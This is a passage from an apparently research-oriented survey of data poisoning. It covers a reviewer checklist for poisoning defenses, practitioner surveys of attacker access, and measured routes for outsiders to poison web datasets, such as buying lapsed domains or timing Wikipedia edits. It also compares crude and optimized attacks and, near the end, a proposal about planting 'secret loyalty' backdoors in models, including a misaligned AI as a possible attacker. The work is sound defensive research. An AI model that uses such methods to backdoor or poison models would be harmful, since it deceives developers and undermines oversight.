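A guarantee also holds only within its threat model. A certificate for up to nine poisons gives no assurance against ten, and developers rarely know how many poisons an attacker could add. Adaptive tests are still necessary for deep networks at the poisoning budgets in most attack papers.

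### A protocol for reviewers

A reviewer can check most of the following from a paper and its code, without training anything:

1. **The assumption.** Find the sentence that states what must be true of poisons for the defense to work, such as "poisons form a separate cluster." If there isn't one, ask for it.
2. **The attack on it.** At least one attack should try to make that assumption false. It should use the access that the paper's threat model allows, so an attacker who controls training is the wrong test for a defense against poisoned data alone.
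3. **The attack without the defense.** Ask for the ASR on an undefended model trained in the same way. An attack that already fails there can't support the defense.
4. **The intermediate aim.** Look for a measurement showing that the attack did what its designers intended, such as bringing poisons closer to clean data.
5. **The effort.** Compare the number of settings and training runs spent on the attack with those spent on the defense. Two settings against two hundred is a reason to ask for more.
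6. **The budgets.** The paper should cover small budgets as well as the usual 1% and 5%, and increase the number of poisons until an attack succeeds or clearly stops being realistic.
7. **The defender's knowledge.** Check whether the defense receives information that a developer wouldn't have. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues note that most defenses for regression assume the defender knows what fraction of the data is poisoned.
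8. **The score.** Ask for the result of the strongest attack, with clean accuracy and the spread over repeated runs. An average over attacks lets several easy wins hide one failure.
9. **The limited-knowledge result.** Ask for this too, under its own label, so that readers can see how much protection depends on keeping the defense secret.
10. **Any guarantee.** Check the number of poisons it covers, whether it allows replacements as well as additions, and the accuracy of the certified model. Compare that number with the budgets in the attack tests.
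11. **The wording.** If every attack failed, the abstract should name the attacks and budgets that the defense withstood. Only a proof justifies calling it secure against all attacks, and then only within the proof's assumptions.

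## Practitioner surveys and measurements of attacker access

Every poisoning experiment, including a test of a defense, assumes that the attacker got the poisons into the training data. Researchers have examined this assumption by surveying people who build machine-learning systems and by measuring how much of a public dataset an outsider could control. The results seem to conflict, because few practitioners report that outsiders can reach their training data, yet in 2023 anyone with $60 could have taken control of about 40,000 images in a popular web dataset.

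### What practitioners worry about

The best-known evidence that companies fear poisoning is an interview study by Microsoft staff. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) interviewed the person who built the models and the person responsible for security at 28 organizations. The interviewers went through a list of 11 attacks and asked which one would affect the organization most. Ten organizations picked poisoning, six picked model stealing (copying a model by querying it), and four picked backdoors, a separate option. The published counts add up to 29, although each of the 28 organizations could pick only one attack.

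Schwarzschild and colleagues cite this study as showing that companies are "significantly more afraid of data poisoning than other threats". A split of ten choices to six is too small to support that claim. If organizations were equally likely to pick either attack, a gap of four or more would arise by chance about 45% of the time.

Siva Kumar and colleagues also asked which attack would hurt each organization most, not which was most likely, so a company could name poisoning while thinking that nobody would ever try it. One security analyst called attacks on machine learning "futuristic" compared with phishing and malware. Only five of the 28 organizations had working knowledge of such attacks, and only six were ready to assign staff to the problem. The researchers suggest that poisoning may have ranked first because people remembered Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that began posting abuse after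 Twitter users sent it harmful messages. A financial company mentioned Tay when explaining its fear of inappropriate recommendations.

A newer survey, *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026), covered only 12 professionals, too few to update the ranking, but it gives some idea of what such answers measure. The team recruited some of the respondents at a 2023 conference for women in cybersecurity. Respondents with a security background were more likely to be concerned about attacks on machine learning, while a machine learning background made no clear difference. The team ran six such tests without correcting for multiple comparisons, and only the link with work experience in privacy (p = 0.001) would survive a standard correction. The paper's text reports that link for privacy education instead, which contradicts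 its table.

Another of their results suggests that people worry about systems they have never used. Of eight participants with experience of neural networks, one had worked with generative adversarial networks, but four saw security problems in them. These answers are better evidence of what people have read or studied than of how often attacks happen or how easy they would be. They may still be correct, since people can learn about a weakness by reading.

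### Who can reach company training data

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, mostly asked practitioners about facts they should know, such as where their data comes from and who can access it. Between April and July 2023, 271 people who worked directly with AI models or data completed at least part of an anonymous 43-question survey, and 201 answered every question. The team recruited participants through social media, personal contacts and online communities, and did not pay them. About half had models in production. A third worked at companies with fewer than 50 employees, and 28% at companies with more than 1,000.

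Each participant described one project and classified its training data, test data, model and model outputs as "accessible to 3rd party", "under access control" or "not accessible at all". About 18 people (6.6%) reported that outsiders could access the training data, and 71.6% reported that outsiders could not. The rest gave no usable answer. Because of sampling error alone, the true figure for outsider access could be anywhere from about 4% to 10%.

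A backdoor attacker also has to get inputs containing the trigger into the trained model. Only 4.7% of participants gave outsiders access to both the training data and the model's inputs. A much larger share, 32.8%, let outsiders submit inputs and see the outputs but gave them no access to the training data or the model, so attacks on already trained models are possible in many more cases.

The question about access doesn't distinguish between reading a dataset and writing to it, though, and a poisoner needs to write to it. Some of the 18 people may have published a dataset that anyone can download but nobody outside the company can change. Others may have answered "not accessible" about a dataset made of web pages that strangers wrote. Schwarzschild and colleagues point out that many developers also build datasets from the emails and files their systems receive, so customers contribute training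 data without access to the company's servers.

Grosse and colleagues partly addressed this by asking what share of the training data came from public sources. Among respondents whose data was inaccessible, 47.1% used no public data, but at least 42% took 1% or more of their data from public sources, and 10% took over three-quarters from them.

That group can't be the full 71.6%, because people who used no public data would then make up at least 33.7% of the sample (47.1% of 71.6%), and the paper reports 30.3%. The percentages fit a group of 121 people, probably those who answered "not accessible at all". If so, the 71.6% also includes people who chose "under access control", which is a weaker claim because employees, clients or contractors may have access.

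### How this compares with the budgets in papers

Grosse and colleagues used Cinà and colleagues' literature survey to compare the public share of the data with the budgets in published attacks. In their comparison, "poisoning" means attacks that lower a model's overall accuracy.

| Share of the training data | Poisoning papers that alter this much | Backdoor papers that alter this much | Participants with this much public data |
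|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 30.3% |
| Under 10% | 1 | 12 | 20.4% |
| 10% to 30% | 13 | 20 | Under 10.7% |
| Over 30% | 3 | – | Under 30.3% |

Another 20.7% of participants did not answer. The last two shares are upper limits because the answer options did not match the ranges in the papers.

Most of the papers assume an attacker who alters 10% to 30% of the data, which Grosse and colleagues describe as the least common situation in practice. The questionnaire contributed to that result because its options jumped from "10%-15%" to "25%-50%", so a respondent whose data was 20% public had no correct answer.

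Their broader criticism, that papers assume the attacker controls too much data, doesn't depend on the missing option. Outsiders write public data, but no single attacker could alter all of it. A company that takes 80% of its images from the web might face an attacker who controls a thousandth of them. The public share is therefore an upper limit on what an outsider could poison through those sources, and budgets of 10% to 30% are probably even less realistic than they appear in the comparison.

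The criticism applies less to the attacks in the Maryland benchmark, which usually poison 1% or less of the data. These all fall in the "under 10%" row, along with the language-model attacks that poison less than a thousandth of 1%. Grosse and colleagues recommend that researchers study budgets below 10%, but that range is so wide that an attack within it could still require poisoning more data than a real attacker could.

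People with more AI experience and people whose projects were further along took slightly less of their training data from public sources (correlations of −0.23 and −0.24). Knowledge of AI security had no detectable relationship with any of the access questions. Together with the results from Kakkad and colleagues, this suggests that security training may change how much people worry without changing how their company handles data, although neither study was designed to test that.

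In an earlier survey, *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), several of the same researchers concluded that attacks on machine learning are less common than ordinary security incidents. Grosse and colleagues suggest that limited access may partly explain this. They also warn that participants could report only the channels they knew about, so the real exposure may be larger.

### Access to language-model data

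He and colleagues ask whether papers on language models justify the access they give the attacker. Their table groups earlier attacks by what the attacker controls and by the stage of training or use. "Partial" access means the attacker can add some examples or change some existing ones.

| Access to data | Access to the model | Stage, with number of papers listed |
|---|---|---|
| Partial | None | Pretraining (2), instruction tuning (5), preference learning (3), fine-tuning (3), examples in prompts (2), document retrieval (3), agents (1) |
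| Full | None | Fine-tuning (3) |
| Full | Full | Preference learning (2), fine-tuning (4), agents (2) |

One paper appears in three places, so the table covers 28 papers.

He and colleagues argue that an attacker would struggle to get even partial access at most of these stages. Developers rarely disclose their training data. Meta trains its Llama models mostly on web pages, but first filters out unsafe and low-quality text. Developers supervise the people who write and label the examples for instruction tuning and preference learning. Customers usually collect their own fine-tuning data, and these datasets are small enough to check. Companies also use encryption and limits on who can log in to protect the databases that a model searches for documents.

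The argument is persuasive for data that developers or customers write themselves. It is weaker for pretraining, because Meta's filters control which web pages the company keeps but not who wrote them. A filter that removes abuse and badly written text would probably not remove a well-written page containing a trigger phrase. For this stage, He and colleagues recommend that researchers study weaknesses in web crawling, so they accept that an outsider may be able to add data to the training set. They object that most papers assume this access without showing how the attacker gets it.

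Full access to the training data can also be realistic. A customer who uploads fine-tuning data to a provider's service controls all of it, so an attacker who wants to remove the model's safety training can simply be a customer, with no need to break in. A paper about this attacker doesn't show that a stranger could poison another customer's data.

### How much of an image search one website supplies

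A developer who needs pictures of dogs might search for "dog" and save the results. To estimate how much of such a dataset one attacker could control, Schwarzschild and colleagues searched Google Images for each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and counted how many of the first 100 results came from each source.

| Search term | Images from the largest source | Images from the five largest sources |
|---|---|---|
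| Frog | 5 | 20 |
| Deer | 6 | 25 |
| Airplane | 7 | 23 |
| Bird | 7 | 24 |
| Cat | 8 | 29 |
| Automobile | 9 | 31 |
| Horse | 9 | 24 |
| Ship | 9 | 29 |
| Truck | 9 | 30 |
| Dog | 14 | 36 |

The largest source supplied an average of 8.3 of the 100 images in each class. The Maryland benchmark lets the attacker poison 10% of a class, which would be ten images here. Only the largest source of dog pictures could supply that many. For every other class, the attacker would need to control at least two websites, and those would have to be the ones that rank highest in the search.

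An attacker is unlikely to own the largest source, but some popular image sites accept uploads from anyone, and an attacker could upload to several without owning any. The count also stops at 100 results per class, while CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class. A developer who collected that many would have to go much further down the results or use other searches, where the largest source's share could be quite different. The test is a useful check on the benchmark's budget, but it covers one search engine and ten common words.

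### Buying part of a web dataset

Many large image datasets are distributed as lists of web addresses and captions, so everyone who wants to train on one has to download the images from those addresses. If a website's owner lets its domain name lapse, someone else can buy the name and decide what later downloaders receive. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) measured how much of each dataset an attacker could take over this way.

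The table gives a selection of their results from 2023. The last column multiplies the affordable share by the size of the dataset.

| Dataset | Images | On lapsed domains | Share available for $1,000, at least | Approximate number of images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | 0.01% | 230,000 |
| COYO-700M | 747 million | 1.51% | 0.10% | 750,000 |
| LAION-400M | 408 million | 0.71% | 0.05% | 200,000 |
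| Conceptual 12M | 12 million | 1.19% | 0.12% | 14,000 |
| CC-3M | 3.3 million | 1.04% | 0.08% | 2,600 |
| FaceScrub | 100,000 | 4.51% | 0.61% | 600 |
| PubFig | 60,000 | 6.48% | 0.32% | 190 |

An attacker could control at least 0.01% of each dataset in the study for no more than $60 a year. In the paper's text, the share an attacker could control for $1,000 ranges from 0.02% to 0.79%, apparently based on an earlier measurement in 2022. The same money controls a larger share of older datasets because more of their domains have lapsed, but these datasets are also smaller. For $1,000, an attacker could control a share of PubFig more than 30 times as large as the share of LAION-2B-en, but about a thousandth as many images.

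New datasets are also exposed. COYO-700M took almost a year to collect, and on the day of its release, lapsed domains that cost less than $1,000 to buy already hosted 0.1% of its images.

An attacker who controls a web address can use it to poison a dataset only if people still download the dataset. Carlini and colleagues bought six lapsed domains for each dataset and recorded the requests they received, without sending back any images. After setting aside ordinary web traffic, they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They looked for signs that anyone had already used this method and found none.

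They also tested whether this access would be enough to do harm. On their own copy of LAION-400M, they replaced 1,000 images, all from domains that an attacker could have bought for $1,000 in total, and trained a model that matches images to text. The model misclassified the target image as intended in 60% of cases. In a second test, more than 90% of the attacks made a filter flag a chosen image as unsafe. The paper is unusual among attack experiments in poisoning only data that an attacker could demonstrably have gained control of.

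The attacker in these tests could not edit the captions but could put a completely different picture under an existing caption. The result is closer to a wrong label than to a clean-label attack, although clean-label attacks have a similar restriction.

### Editing Wikipedia before a snapshot

Developers who train on Wikipedia usually use a saved copy of the whole encyclopedia. Moderators revert most vandalism quickly, but a bad edit that is present when Wikipedia saves the page stays in that copy even after a moderator fixes the live article. Wikipedia makes these copies on a predictable schedule, so an attacker could time an edit to appear just before the page is saved.

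Carlini and colleagues used only records of past edits and reversions to estimate that malicious edits to 6.5% of English Wikipedia articles could get into a snapshot. For the other languages they studied, the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%.

These figures describe how often a well-timed edit would survive. They don't measure how much of Wikipedia one person could rewrite, and Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that bans and limits on editing would probably stop anyone from reaching 6.5%. The estimate is better evidence about an attacker who edits a few dozen articles, because those restrictions matter less at that scale. It is cautious in some respects, since it assumes only one attempt per article.

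### What has changed since

Carlini and colleagues told the maintainers of the datasets about both problems. Six datasets, including LAION-400M and CC-3M, now publish a cryptographic hash for each image, a short code that changes if the file changes at all. The team also added an option to the most popular download program to check the codes and discard any image that doesn't match. This option protects developers against images swapped after the maintainers calculated the codes.

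The check may discourage developers because it discards so many images. Of the 3.3 million images in CC-3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the originals, so a developer who checked the codes would lose 62% of the available images. Most of the mismatched images had probably changed for harmless reasons, such as a website resizing its pictures. A looser check that tolerates small changes would keep more of them, but an attacker could design a poison to pass it.

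Three of the datasets in the study came out after the first version of the paper, and none of them included hashes. Hashes also can't detect poison that was already there when the maintainers made the list. For Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues proposed saving articles in random order, or holding each copy back for a day so it could include moderators' corrections. Wikimedia acknowledged the weakness, but the paper doesn't report that Wikimedia adopted either proposal. Domain prices and the set of lapsed domains change, so the 2023 figures are not current estimates for any particular dataset.

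### Why both kinds of evidence can be right

The survey by Grosse and colleagues mostly concerns finished datasets on company servers, while the measurements by Carlini and colleagues concern the sources of web data. A company that keeps outsiders off its servers can still train on web images that an outsider chose.

The two studies also count different things. The survey gives a small company with a table of sensor readings the same weight as a laboratory that trains on a large part of the web. Over half of the participants worked with inputs of 10 to 1,000 values each, and large image datasets were uncommon, so few of these companies would have reason to download LAION-400M.

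But 48.1% of the participants fine-tuned someone else's model on their own data. A hospital that fine-tunes a public image model on its private scans could truthfully answer that outsiders have no access to its training data, even though an outsider may have poisoned the web images used to train the original model. The poison would still have to survive fine-tuning and affect a task the hospital uses the model for. Even so, a single poisoned web dataset could reach many companies that never downloaded it, through models trained on it.

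The table below matches data sources with attacks from the literature. The figures for search results, lapsed domains, Wikipedia and web comments come from measurements, and the other budgets are rough judgments.

| Data source | Who can write to it | Plausible budget | Published attacks that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private company records | Employees, contractors or an intruder | None for an ordinary outsider, possibly a large share for an insider | Dirty-label backdoors, or poisoned readings from many identical sensors |
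| Emails, uploads and feedback from users | Anyone who uses the product | Depends on limits per account | Clean-label attacks on malware detectors, or attacks on models that update continuously |
| Images from a search engine | Website owners and people who upload images | At most 5% to 14% of the first 100 results for one source, usually far less | Gradient matching if someone checks the images, patch backdoors if nobody does |
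| Lists of image addresses with fixed captions | Anyone who buys a lapsed domain | 0.01% for up to $60 a year if downloaders don't check hashes | Different pictures placed under existing captions |
| Wikipedia snapshots | Anyone who can edit | A small number of articles, each with perhaps a 6.5% chance of keeping the edit | Text backdoors that need few documents |
| Comments on web pages | Anyone who can post | About 0.13% of the comments posted | Text backdoors, if the attacker can post on a very large scale |
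| Instruction and preference data | The developer's staff and hired annotators | None for most outsiders, perhaps dozens of examples for one annotator | Fine-tuning backdoors that need about 100 examples |
| A finished model from someone else | Whoever trained or published it | All of the training | TrojanZoo's attacks and Grond |

Whether a given number of poisons would be enough still depends on the model, the behavior and the amount of competing clean data.

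None of these sources closely matches the Maryland benchmark's from-scratch test, in which the attacker can poison 1% of the data and the developer checks the images closely. Someone who buys lapsed domains can replace whole pictures, but $1,000 buys control of less than 1% of the data, and many people who download millions of images won't look at them. An insider at a company might reach 1% easily, but could perhaps change the labels too. The closest match is a developer who collects a modest number of images from a search engine and looks through them, provided the attacker controls several of the main sources.

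A better survey would ask who can add or change training examples, how many they could add in a month, and who would look at them before training. It would also ask these questions about any model the company fine-tunes, although many companies wouldn't know the answers.

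## Recorded attacks compared with optimized attacks

An attacker who buys a lapsed domain or edits a Wikipedia article must still decide what to put there. Much of the research on image poisoning assumes that the attacker optimizes pixel changes on a surrogate model. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, argue that people who attack real machine-learning systems rarely use such sophisticated methods. Four of the six authors worked at companies. In slides for a 2023 talk, Apruzzese and colleagues trace the project to a research seminar where people from industry kept saying that "real attackers guess".

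### The evidence that attackers guess

The case studies all concern evasion, in which an attacker changes an input so that a trained model misclassifies it. The most detailed one examines a security company's phishing detector, which uses image classifiers to spot fake login pages. In July 2022, the detector gave uncertain results for 9,174 pages that imitated the 40 most popular targets. Two of the researchers looked through 4,600 of them and picked out the first 100 that might have been built to fool a model. The attackers had blurred the logo on 23 of these pages, cropped images on 20 and left out the imitated company's name on 16. None of these tricks requires computing a gradient, and phishers have used such tricks against text-recognition software for decades.

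The sample favors crude attacks because it contains only pages that the detector classified with low confidence. The detector would have classified a well-optimized page as harmless with high confidence, so the analysts would never have seen it. Apruzzese and colleagues also concede that they can't tell for certain from a finished page how the attacker made it.

They also searched the AI Incident Database, which held more than 1,600 reports in August 2022. The keyword "evasion" returned two results and "adversarial machine learning" returned six. They don't report a search for "poisoning", so these counts are very weak evidence of how often people poison data.

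Two competitions gave similar evidence about skill. In 2021, contestants had to alter ten phishing pages to get past seven detectors, and four teams got every page past every detector. The winning pair needed 320 queries to the detectors and finished on day 42, while a contestant working alone needed 608 queries and finished on day 12. Papers often measure an attack's effort by its number of queries. By that measure, the winning attack took about half the effort, although it took two people instead of one and more than three times as long. In a malware competition a year earlier, the winner hid each malicious program inside another program, which got past every detector, including one that had stopped 77% of the malware submitted.

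Later researchers still use the argument. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) cites the lack of recorded cases as one reason to think that defending network intrusion detectors against gradient-based evasion takes a lot of resources and brings little benefit. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) adds a complication, because an attacker could optimize without gradients by trying random changes to a file, keeping whichever works best and repeating. Attackers may therefore be optimizing even where the evidence shows that they don't compute gradients.

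### Which parts apply to poisoning

Guessing suits evasion because the attacker can see whether an attempt worked and try again. A poisoner may wait months for the victim to train, and can't tell from a failure whether the developer filtered out the poisons, the model didn't learn from them or the trigger was badly chosen. Random search has the same problem, since each attempt needs a newly trained model. The case studies therefore can't establish that poisoners would guess too. Those who do will need guesses that work without much adjustment.

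The team's advice on threat models applies better to data poisoning. They want researchers to describe the whole system an attacker faces, including whatever collects the training data. Their example is Facebook's spam defense, which checks for automated behavior, then for fake or stolen accounts, then for unusual activity, before examining the content. A blocked spammer usually can't tell which check stopped them. An attacker who wanted to post poisoned comments on 192,000 web pages could face similar checks on many sites before any of the text reached a developer's data filter.

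They also recommend estimating what an attack costs, including people's time. Of the 88 papers they reviewed from four security conferences between 2019 and 2021, 27% didn't mention cost, and only three gave a figure in money. In a discussion the team reproduces, the head of AI at the security company Sophos said that the expensive part of an attack is the engineering rather than the optimization, because the attacker needs a tool that produces varied attacks with no obvious feature in common. A poisoner who puts one odd phrase into 250 documents faces the same difficulty, since a defender who recognizes the phrase can search for the other documents.

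Attackers also have alternatives to poisoning. A smuggler who wants a bag to pass a scanner could poison the scanner's training data, but could also hide the object better or bribe a guard. Papers on poisoning usually compare poisoning attacks only with each other, even though these alternatives may be why real attackers avoid poisoning.

Eighteen of the 88 papers were about poisoning: 7 of the 47 from 2019 and 2020, and 11 of the 41 from 2021. Apruzzese and colleagues suspect the rise came from the Microsoft interviews in which companies named poisoning as their main worry. If so, the interviews may have influenced what researchers chose to study, even though they covered too few companies to rank companies' fears.

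### Tay and the Pravda network

*Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026), a memorandum for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, presents four prominent real-world cases and concludes that poisoning is "no longer a hypothetical vulnerability". Two of the four are research projects, which show that an attack could work but not that anyone carried one out. One is the 2023 work on Wikipedia and LAION by Carlini and colleagues, who poisoned only their own copy of a dataset. The other is a 2018 study of models that recommend doses of warfarin, a blood thinner.

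The remaining two cases involved real people trying to spread harmful or misleading material, and neither required an optimized poison.

| | Tay, 2016 | Pravda network |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Abusive messages to a chatbot that adapted to its users | Mass publishing, with some content placed in Wikipedia |
| Access | A Twitter account | The network's own websites and pages open to public editing |
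| Skill | Writing posts | Publishing on a large scale |
| Likely goal | Making the chatbot post abuse | Spreading pro-Russian content, possibly to AI models as well as readers |
| Evidence of effect | Tay posted abuse in public | Material is where models may collect or retrieve it |

Tay's behavior was public, and Microsoft took the chatbot offline within a day. But some of its worst posts only repeated sentences that users had told it to repeat, which didn't require any change in its training. The best-known example of poisoning is therefore a mixture of corrupted learning and misuse, and the posts alone don't show how much came from each.

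The Pravda network, a Russian-linked group of websites, is harder to assess. Hershkovitz writes that its content "may later be scraped" into training data or retrieved by a model when it answers a question. He counts both as poisoning because his definition includes the sources that AI systems consult, while the usual definition covers only training data. The distinction matters because blocking the website fixes the problem only if the chatbot found the false story through a web search. If the story has affected the model's weights, the developer may have to retrain the model.

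An investigator could test whether a false story came from retrieval or training by asking the model the same questions with web search on and off. If the story appears only with search on, retrieval is the likely cause. If it appears with search off, the investigator still has to show that the model learned it from this network, because other media may have made the same claims. Comparing the model with a version trained before the network published the story would help, as would searching the training data if the developer allowed it.

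Whether a propagandist intended to influence chatbots cannot be inferred from whether chatbots were influenced, since a deliberate attempt may fail and articles written only for human readers may influence a chatbot by accident. Publishing a large number of articles is consistent with either plan, because it also helps a website appear in search results.

### Optimized poisons that anyone can make

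Non-experts also use optimized poisons. People downloaded Fawkes, the face-photograph tool, more than 500,000 times, and its users didn't need to understand gradients because the software did the calculations for them.

Nightshade, which researchers at the University of Chicago released in 2024, applies the idea to art. It makes small changes to a picture so that an image generator's network represents it as something else. An altered picture of a dog might have features close to those of a cat, and a generator trained on enough of these pictures could start drawing cats when asked for dogs. An artist only has to choose a picture and run the program. Many users want to discourage companies from training on their work without permission, a goal unlike that of most attackers in the literature.

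These tools reduce the effort needed to poison data because one team supplies the expertise and everyone else can use it for free. A criminal group could similarly sell poisoning software to people who lack that expertise.

Download counts don't measure effect, though. Some people who download the program never run it or never post the altered pictures, and a developer may not collect the pictures that others post. To show that Nightshade had damaged a deployed generator, someone would need to know that the developer trained on altered pictures and then compare the generator with one trained without them. Outsiders can seldom do this, because developers rarely disclose their training data. Nightshade's changes could also fail against unfamiliar networks, as Fawkes's changes did.

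### Why a crude attack may be the better choice

An attacker without a ready-made tool has to choose between a simple attack, such as a plain trigger with a wrong label, and an optimized one. The rough comparison below is based on results from image experiments.

| | Plain trigger and wrong label | Optimized poison with a correct label |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Choose a trigger and a label | Train a surrogate, guess how the victim trains and, for a targeted attack, obtain the target image |
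| Work per poison | Paste a patch | About 43 seconds of computing in MetaPoison |
| Unfamiliar victim | BadNets led the TrojanZoo test in which the dataset changed, at 77% | Gradient matching fell from 45% on the surrogate's architecture to 8% on VGG11 |
| Visible to a reviewer | The wrong label and often the patch | Often nothing |

MetaPoison took six hours on one graphics processor to make 500 poisons, or about 43 seconds each. That is inexpensive, so the computing probably doesn't deter attackers. They lack information about the victim, which more computing can only partly replace. A plain trigger needs much less of that information. For example, the gibberish documents in the 2025 language-model study worked on models of four sizes without any tuning.

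Placing crude poisons can also be cheap. At the 2023 price of $60 for about 40,000 images in LAION-400M, each image cost 0.15 cents. An optimized image would cost the same to place, plus the cost of preparing it. If crude poisons are less effective, the attacker may be able to compensate by adding more of them.

Let p be an attack's chance of success, C its cost and V what success is worth to the attacker. Optimizing pays only if:

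> (p_optimized − p_crude) × V > C_optimized − C_crude.

When a crude attack already succeeds almost every time, optimization can barely raise its success rate. The ordinary patch backdoor that Qi and colleagues tested succeeded 99.9% of the time with 150 poisoned samples and no defense, so optimization could have added at most 0.1 percentage points.

### When optimization earns its cost

A small budget is a weak reason to optimize on its own, since those 150 poisons were only 0.3% of CIFAR-10. It becomes a good reason when the attacker also has to keep the labels correct and can't add a trigger to the input later. Gradient matching was designed for that situation, and with 0.05% of the images poisoned, it succeeded on most of the few ImageNet targets tested.

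The extra work can also be justified when a defender actively filters the data. Against the filter SPECTRE, the adaptive patch attack by Qi and colleagues had a success rate 94 percentage points higher than the ordinary patch attack. The gain came from changes to the labels and triggers that someone who understood the filter could have made by hand, without computing gradients. The competition winners similarly relied on their knowledge of web pages and malware.

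Researchers have fewer kinds of attack to choose from for text, because they have no good way to optimize text poisons. An attacker targeting a language model will probably use readable documents with a trigger or a repeated claim, whatever their resources. Better optimization methods would change this, and researchers are likely to develop them before criminals do.

### What the incident record leaves out

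People notice attacks that cause visible trouble. The users who manipulated Tay wanted an audience, so they made their success public. The victim of a backdoor or a targeted attack may see only an occasional error and never suspect the training data.

Suppose attackers carried out 100 crude attacks and 100 optimized ones, and victims noticed 50 of the crude attacks and one of the optimized ones. The record would list 50 times as many crude attacks as optimized ones, although both kinds were equally common. The ratio in the record depends on how often victims detect each kind as well as how often attackers use it, and nobody has measured the detection rates.

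The record still has some value. A hidden attack needs an attacker with a motive, and the cost argument gives a reason to expect crude methods even without incident data. Direct searches for traces are also better evidence than a lack of news reports. Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that somebody had bought lapsed domains to poison datasets, which would have left evidence, and found none. But their search covered only that route and ended in 2023.

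Most recorded attacks also come from people with modest goals. Apruzzese and colleagues explain that professional spammers earn little from each post and so have to post a great deal, which makes careful, low-volume attacks a poor investment. For an intelligence agency that wants to influence one military system, however, V could be so large that even a small improvement in p would justify months of work.

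### Studying attacks before anyone uses them

*ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a rough note from the research organization Forethought, starts from attackers of this kind. The attacker might be a foreign power with strong hacking skills, an employee of an AI company or a misaligned AI system. The attack the note describes in most detail gives a model a "secret loyalty", a hidden goal of serving some person, which the model passes on to the systems it helps build. The author thinks such attacks could become catastrophic only once AI matches human experts at AI research, but expresses limited confidence in the note as a whole.

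The proposed experiments include a far more elaborate attack than any on record. An attacker steals a model's weights partway through training, trains a copy to be secretly loyal, and measures how the copy's weights changed. The attacker then searches for innocent-looking data that would push the original model's weights in the same direction. This method closely resembles gradient matching and makes sense only for an attacker who has deep access and expects the developer to inspect the data.

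Even this attacker might prefer a simpler attack. Forethought suspects that AI companies can't yet reliably stop somebody from replacing a deployed model with another one. As long as that is true, swapping in a disloyal model would probably be easier than poisoning the original. The argument that attackers take the easiest route therefore applies to powerful attackers too, but which route is easiest changes as companies block the easier ones.

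Researchers have good reason to study difficult attacks early. Forethought argues mainly that good defenses take many rounds of attack and repair, which researchers should finish before the danger arrives. Early tests could also show when an attack is becoming feasible, and which security measures take so long to build that companies should start now. In poisoning, an attacker can place data years before a developer trains on it, so a defense that arrives after the first serious incident may come too late for models already trained on that data.

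Worst-case research doesn't show a developer what to fix first. A company that accepts unchecked labels from strangers has a more urgent problem than gradient matching, and Apruzzese and colleagues say companies can reasonably put common threats first. They also think researchers can appropriately study attackers with perfect knowledge, as long as the papers state that assumption. They object to papers that leave the attacker's access and costs unclear.

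Better records would help settle how much the two kinds of attack differ in practice. Apruzzese and colleagues call for forensic methods and end their paper by conceding that real attackers may compute gradients, "but we cannot prove it yet". Forethought wants companies to keep a tamper-proof record of everything a model trains on, mainly so they can filter and audit the data. An investigator could also use this record to trace a model's strange behavior to particular examples and look for signs that someone had optimized them.
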